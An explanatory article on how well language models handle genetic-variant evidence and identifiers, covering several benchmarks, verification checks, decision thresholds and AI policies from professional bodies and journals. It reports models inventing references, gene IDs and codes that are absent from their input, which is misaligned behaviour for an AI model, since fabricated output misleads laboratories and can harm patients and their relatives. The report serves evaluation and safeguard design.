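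*CGBENCH* (Queen, Zhang and Zou, 2025) gave eight models the full text of a paper, the variant and disease, and the experts' guidelines. The models were fairly good at telling whether the evidence pointed towards harm or harmlessness, and 86% of GPT-4o's answers to this matched ClinGen's. But when the models had to give the exact code, at most 42% of their answers matched.

The models also accepted weak evidence too easily. In another test, on whether a paper met the conditions for a given code, five of the eight models answered yes in 61% to 68% of cases, compared with 43% for the experts.

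A correct code didn't guarantee a correct explanation either. When GPT-4o chose the right code without seeing any examples, its explanation agreed with the experts' only 49% of the time. With 30 examples in the prompt, agreement rose to 70%. Another language model judged the agreement, and it may have rejected some valid explanations that differed from ClinGen's.

*Large Language Models for Variant-Centric Functional Evidence Mining* (Saadat and Fellay, 2026) found that models may also fail to recognise the variant in a paper. The researchers gave two OpenAI models 466 papers that ClinGen's experts had linked to particular variants, along with each variant's rsID, gene and HGVS names. The models couldn't find the variant in 26% to 30% of cases. Papers often use informal or outdated names, and the researchers had designed the system to give no verdict when a match was uncertain.

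When the newer model, o4-mini, found the variant and gave a verdict, it was right 96% of the time about whether the experiments showed damage. Most of the papers showed damage, which made it easier to score high. Among papers that found no damage, o4-mini was right 83% of the time and the older gpt-4o-mini only 37%.

Both models did much worse on the strength of the evidence, which they got right about 35% of the time. Strength determines how much a paper counts towards a variant's classification. A model can therefore find the right paper and report its result correctly, but still lead a laboratory to misclassify the variant.

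## What checks should come before a scientific decision?

A researcher can catch most errors about identifiers with four checks, starting with the easiest. A program can test whether an identifier has the right format, whether it exists, and whether the rest of the answer matches its database record. For the fourth check, a person still has to read the evidence behind the claim.

### One answer, four checks

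Suppose a laboratory has found the Parkinson's variant rs34637584 in a patient and asks a model to draft a database entry. The table shows a hypothetical answer with at least one error for each check to catch.

| Part of the entry | What the model wrote | What is wrong | Check that catches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGVS name | NM_198578.4:c.6055GA | There is no ">" between G and A | Format |
| Ensembl code of the gene | ENSG00000108779 | Ensembl has no such entry | Database query |
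| rsID | rs6025 | The number belongs to a blood-clotting variant | Comparison with the record |
| Position | Chromosome 12, 40734202 (GRCh38) | This is the position in GRCh37 | Comparison with the record |
| Risk | Nearly all carriers develop Parkinson's disease | Estimates cited in ClinVar are 25% to 42.5% | Reading the evidence |

How much a format check catches depends on the vocabulary. It catches almost nothing for rsIDs, but SNOMED CT codes have a check digit. Going by the figures from Born and colleagues, format rules alone would have caught 96% to 99% of the distinct non-existent SNOMED CT codes that models produced from memory. A random last digit is right one time in ten, so a check digit could miss more non-existent codes elsewhere.

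A database query catches codes that look right but don't exist, but it has to specify the edition. In the SNOMED CT study, models mixed in real codes from extensions, which are extra codes that organisations add for their own use. Claude Opus 4.6 used some from the UK's National Health Service and from Kaiser Permanente, a US healthcare company. These codes pass every format rule, but a hospital elsewhere may not be able to use them. The query should also return each code's status, or retired codes will pass. A query is a weak test for rsIDs because so many of the possible numbers are in use.

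The next step is to compare the gene, position, DNA letters and reference genome with the record. ClinVar does much of this for the entries laboratories submit. It rejects a variant if the stated original letter doesn't match the reference genome. If the entry includes an rsID, ClinVar also checks that the rsID's location fits the description. That check would catch the rs6025 error. ClinVar also checks that a disease code refers to a disease rather than, for example, a gene. It tells submitters to check their HGVS names with the programs VariantValidator or Mutalyzer to avoid rejections.

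Comparing the DNA letter isn't enough by itself, because there are only four letters and a wrong position will have the expected one about a quarter of the time. Checking the gene is a better test here, because LRRK2 ends near position 40,369,000 in GRCh38 and the model's position is well beyond that.

ClinVar doesn't check whether a laboratory has classified a variant correctly. It may tell the submitter that a variant classified as harmful is suspiciously common, but this notice is only informational.

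None of the three automated checks would catch the false claim about risk, even after the laboratory corrects the other fields. To find it, someone has to read what the laboratories and papers report about carriers.

Even a real reference needs to be read to check that it supports the claim. CIViC's *AI Editorial Policies*, the rules of an open database on cancer variants, describe a contributor who asks ChatGPT what the variant TP53 R175H does. The references in the answer turn out to be invented, so the contributor finds a real paper that mentions the variant and attaches its number to ChatGPT's text. The paper concerns the right variant, but it may not support any of the entry's claims.

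### Can a model judge the evidence?

Models can apply a rule when the prompt supplies the decisive fact, but they are much less reliable at the overall judgement. *VariantBench* (Basharat, Plotkin and colleagues, 2025) tested three older models on 100 variants and five of the criteria clinical laboratories use. One criterion, PS1, counts as evidence that a variant is harmful if the same amino-acid change is already known to cause disease.

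When they relied on memory, all three models had an F1 of about 0 on PS1. When the prompt stated whether ClinVar listed the change as harmful, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o scored about 1, while Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.08. Even Gemini, the best of the three, gave the right overall classification for only about half the variants. Guessing among the five possible classifications would have been right 20% of the time.

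The answer key for this test also shows why fixed rules can't replace reading. Basharat and colleagues generated it automatically, and one rule counts any frequency from 0.01% to 5% as strong evidence that a variant is harmless. That range includes the Parkinson's variant, at about 0.05%. The guideline behind the rule is to check whether a variant is more common than expected for the disease, which depends on how common the disease is and how many carriers develop it.

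### Why ten identical answers can all be wrong

Researchers often ask a model the same question several times and trust the answer if it repeats. Riasat (2026) tested this practice in March with GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5, in *When Stability Fails*. Each model received one table of gene activity from a lung-cancer dataset, with the statistics needed to select genes, and was told to use nothing else. Riasat ran each prompt ten times at temperature 0 and compared the answers with the output of a standard statistical program.

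The first three rows of the table give the Jaccard index between the model's list and the correct one, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List genes that pass a strict threshold (there were none) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| List the 35 genes in a borderline range | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
| Choose the best 20 of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
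| Gene IDs per run that were not in the input (separate ranking task) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

Each model was almost perfectly consistent from run to run. GPT-5.2 chose the same 20 borderline genes every time, although only five were on the correct list. On every run of the ranking task, Claude returned 20 gene IDs that weren't in the table. The correct answer for the strict threshold was an empty list, so Claude's score of 0 means that it named genes.

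Rewording the question wouldn't have exposed Claude's errors either. Two versions of the borderline task placed different weight on the size of a gene's change. Gemini's two lists had only three genes in common, while Claude's were identical. The new wording justified choosing somewhat different genes, so an identical list isn't a sign of quality.

This small study tested gene IDs with one dataset and one prompt. At temperature 0 a model nearly always picks its most likely token, so ten runs are closer to one observation than to ten. Claude's zeros on every task might also mean that the table didn't reach it intact and it had to produce plausible genes from memory. An ID missing from the input isn't necessarily fabricated, since it could belong to a real gene outside the dataset.

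The study shows that a model's output can be consistent and still completely wrong. One line of code comparing the model's list with the input would have caught all 20 IDs on the first run.

### When repetition or a second model helps

Repeating a query helps filter out errors when wrong answers vary more than right ones. In Groza, Caufield and colleagues' test of phenotype codes, 76% of GPT-4's correct codes appeared in all five runs, but only 28% of its incorrect ones did. If the runs produced 100 distinct codes, 40 right and 60 wrong, keeping only those that appeared in all five would leave about 30 right and 17 wrong. The share of right codes would rise from 40% to 64%, which is useful but still leaves more than a third wrong.

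Repeated tests can also show that a model has become less reliable. Researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, had GPT-4 assess 72 genetics articles and compared the results with experts' assessments. The results differed between consecutive runs, and performance changed over time. Laboratories should therefore keep the test set they used to validate a model and run it again.

Checking a model's answers against a second model's can expose some errors that the first model repeats when asked again. In the SNOMED CT study, the three models tended to fail on the same abbreviations but invented different codes for them, so comparing two of the models would have flagged many of those codes.

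Agreement between models is weaker evidence when both favour the same famous genes. If each model independently guesses "LRRK2" for 30% of unfamiliar variants when a question mentions Parkinson's disease, both will give that answer 9% of the time. Two models guessing independently and evenly among 20,000 genes would almost never agree. Models may also agree because they learned the same mistake from the same web page.

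### Setting a threshold for action

A laboratory can also use the threshold for when a model should abstain, *L*/(1 + *L*), to decide whether to act on an answer. If acting on a right answer gains *B* and acting on a wrong one loses *C*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of being right is above *C*/(*B* + *C*).

| Decision | Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Act only above |
|---|---|---|---|
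| Run a quick experiment on a suggested gene | $8,000 | $2,000 | 20% |
| Start a long animal study | $50,000 | $150,000 | 75% |
| Issue a clinical report | 1 unit of benefit | 99 units of harm | 99% |

A researcher can reasonably follow up a suggestion that is probably wrong, because a failed experiment mainly wastes time and money. A mistake in a clinical report can harm the patient and also, as the UK's Association for Clinical Genomic Science (ACGS, 2024) points out, relatives, because doctors test them for the same variant and may change their care. Clinical geneticists can already abstain from a judgement by labelling a variant a "variant of uncertain significance", and ACGS advises doctors not to base decisions on such variants.

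These thresholds hardly matter if a database holds the answer. Suppose a lookup costs $5 of staff time and always gives the right gene. In the first row of the table, a wrong answer costs $10,000 more than a right one, so skipping the lookup makes sense only if the model is more than 99.95% likely to be right. The laboratory should therefore look up the gene for an rsID, and use thresholds for questions that no record settles, such as which gene to study next.

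A scientific decision also requires a trustworthy probability, and a model's stated confidence may not be one. Confidence can match accuracy overall but be far too high for rare items. Suppose a model gives 95% confidence to each of 1,000 answers, and 950 are right. If 900 of the questions concern common items and the model answers 99% of those correctly, it answers only 59 of the 100 rare ones correctly. A laboratory with a 90% confidence threshold would accept all 100 rare answers, including the 41 wrong ones.

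The laboratory should therefore test the model's confidence on rare items separately, using questions whose answers the laboratory can verify. If the model's true accuracy on these items were only 90%, it would answer 29 in a row correctly less than 5% of the time, so a run of 29 is fair evidence that its accuracy is higher. Equally strong evidence that its accuracy is above 99% would take 299 correct answers in a row.

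Another option is to have a separate program make the decision. In *Zero-Shot Active Feature Acquisition via LLM-Elicitation*, Perets, Vainberg and colleagues (2026) asked a model only how measurements differ between conditions and which ones vary together. A standard algorithm then chose what to measure next. On data from patients with inflammatory bowel disease, this worked better than letting the model decide, even when its prompt included the same extracted facts. The algorithm still depends on those facts being right.

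### What professional bodies and journals require

Most current guidance makes a person responsible for checking the model's output but includes little detail on how to check it. How binding the guidance is depends on who issued it.

CIViC has some of the most specific rules. Since December 2025, contributors have had to read each source themselves, verify every point in an AI-drafted summary against it, and check that every reference exists, is relevant and is valid. They are not allowed to ask a model to decide a variant's clinical relevance. CIViC can enforce these rules by rejecting entries or suspending accounts, but they don't apply to a hospital that uses a model for its own reports.

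The National Society of Genetic Counselors (NSGC, 2026) has adopted a position statement that makes genetic counsellors in the United States responsible for disclosing their use of AI, verifying information and validating clinical interpretations. The statement is a professional standard and doesn't have the force of law.

US clinical laboratories have binding federal rules under the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA). ADLM (2026), a professional body for laboratory medicine, called in February for CLIA to be updated to explicitly cover AI systems, and for experts to agree on standards for validating them. This request to Congress and federal agencies doesn't require laboratories to do anything.

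Medical journals have moved faster. In January, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE, 2026) added a section on AI to its recommendations. *Use of AI by Authors* requires authors to disclose how they used AI and bars them from citing AI-generated material as a primary source. Authors therefore can't use a chatbot's statement that a variant is harmful as the evidence for that claim. *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* asks each journal to have its own AI policy. Authors must follow the recommendations when submitting to journals that have adopted them, and hiding AI use can count as misconduct.

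Publishers differ on whether authors may use AI to generate references. The JAMA Network, a group of medical journals, bans it under a policy updated in August 2026, according to RheumNow's *Updated Guidance for Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Publications* (2026). NISO's *JAMA Network Releases Updated AI Guidance for Authors* (2026) reports that the network also holds authors responsible for the accuracy of everything they submit. JMIR Publications allows AI-suggested references but makes authors responsible for checking that they are real and relevant. Both publishers' policies apply only to people who submit to their journals.

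### Which safeguards have researchers tested?

The safeguards with the best evidence are mostly the automated ones, while professional guidance relies mainly on human review.

| Safeguard | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Format rules | Measured on SNOMED CT codes |
| Direct database lookup | Measured on variants and gene codes |
| Abstaining when two answers disagree | Measured on general-knowledge questions, not on rsIDs |
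| Telling the model the penalty for errors | Measured on general-knowledge questions, not on rsIDs |
| Comparing each field with the record | In routine use at ClinVar, which gives no error rates for it |
| Having an expert verify the output | Required or recommended |
| Disclosing the use of AI | Required or recommended |

Human review may catch fewer errors than the guidance assumes. In the audit by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, most of the invented references in preprints remained in the journal versions. Most of those papers predate the 2026 rules, and reviewers may not have been looking for fake references. But making authors responsible for their reference lists, as they already were, didn't prevent the errors.

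Evidence from everyday clinical use is also limited. In *Artificial intelligence for genomic science*, Rodrigues, Parise and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,040 publications on AI in genomics, a field that includes more than language models. They found that studies reported calibration and tests on outside data inconsistently, and that few followed a system forward in time at several sites.

A laboratory can test its own review process without waiting for such studies. It could plant known errors in 100 draft entries, including some of each kind in the invented Parkinson's example, and count how many its staff catch. Planted errors about risk would be the most informative, because no program would catch the ones that staff miss.
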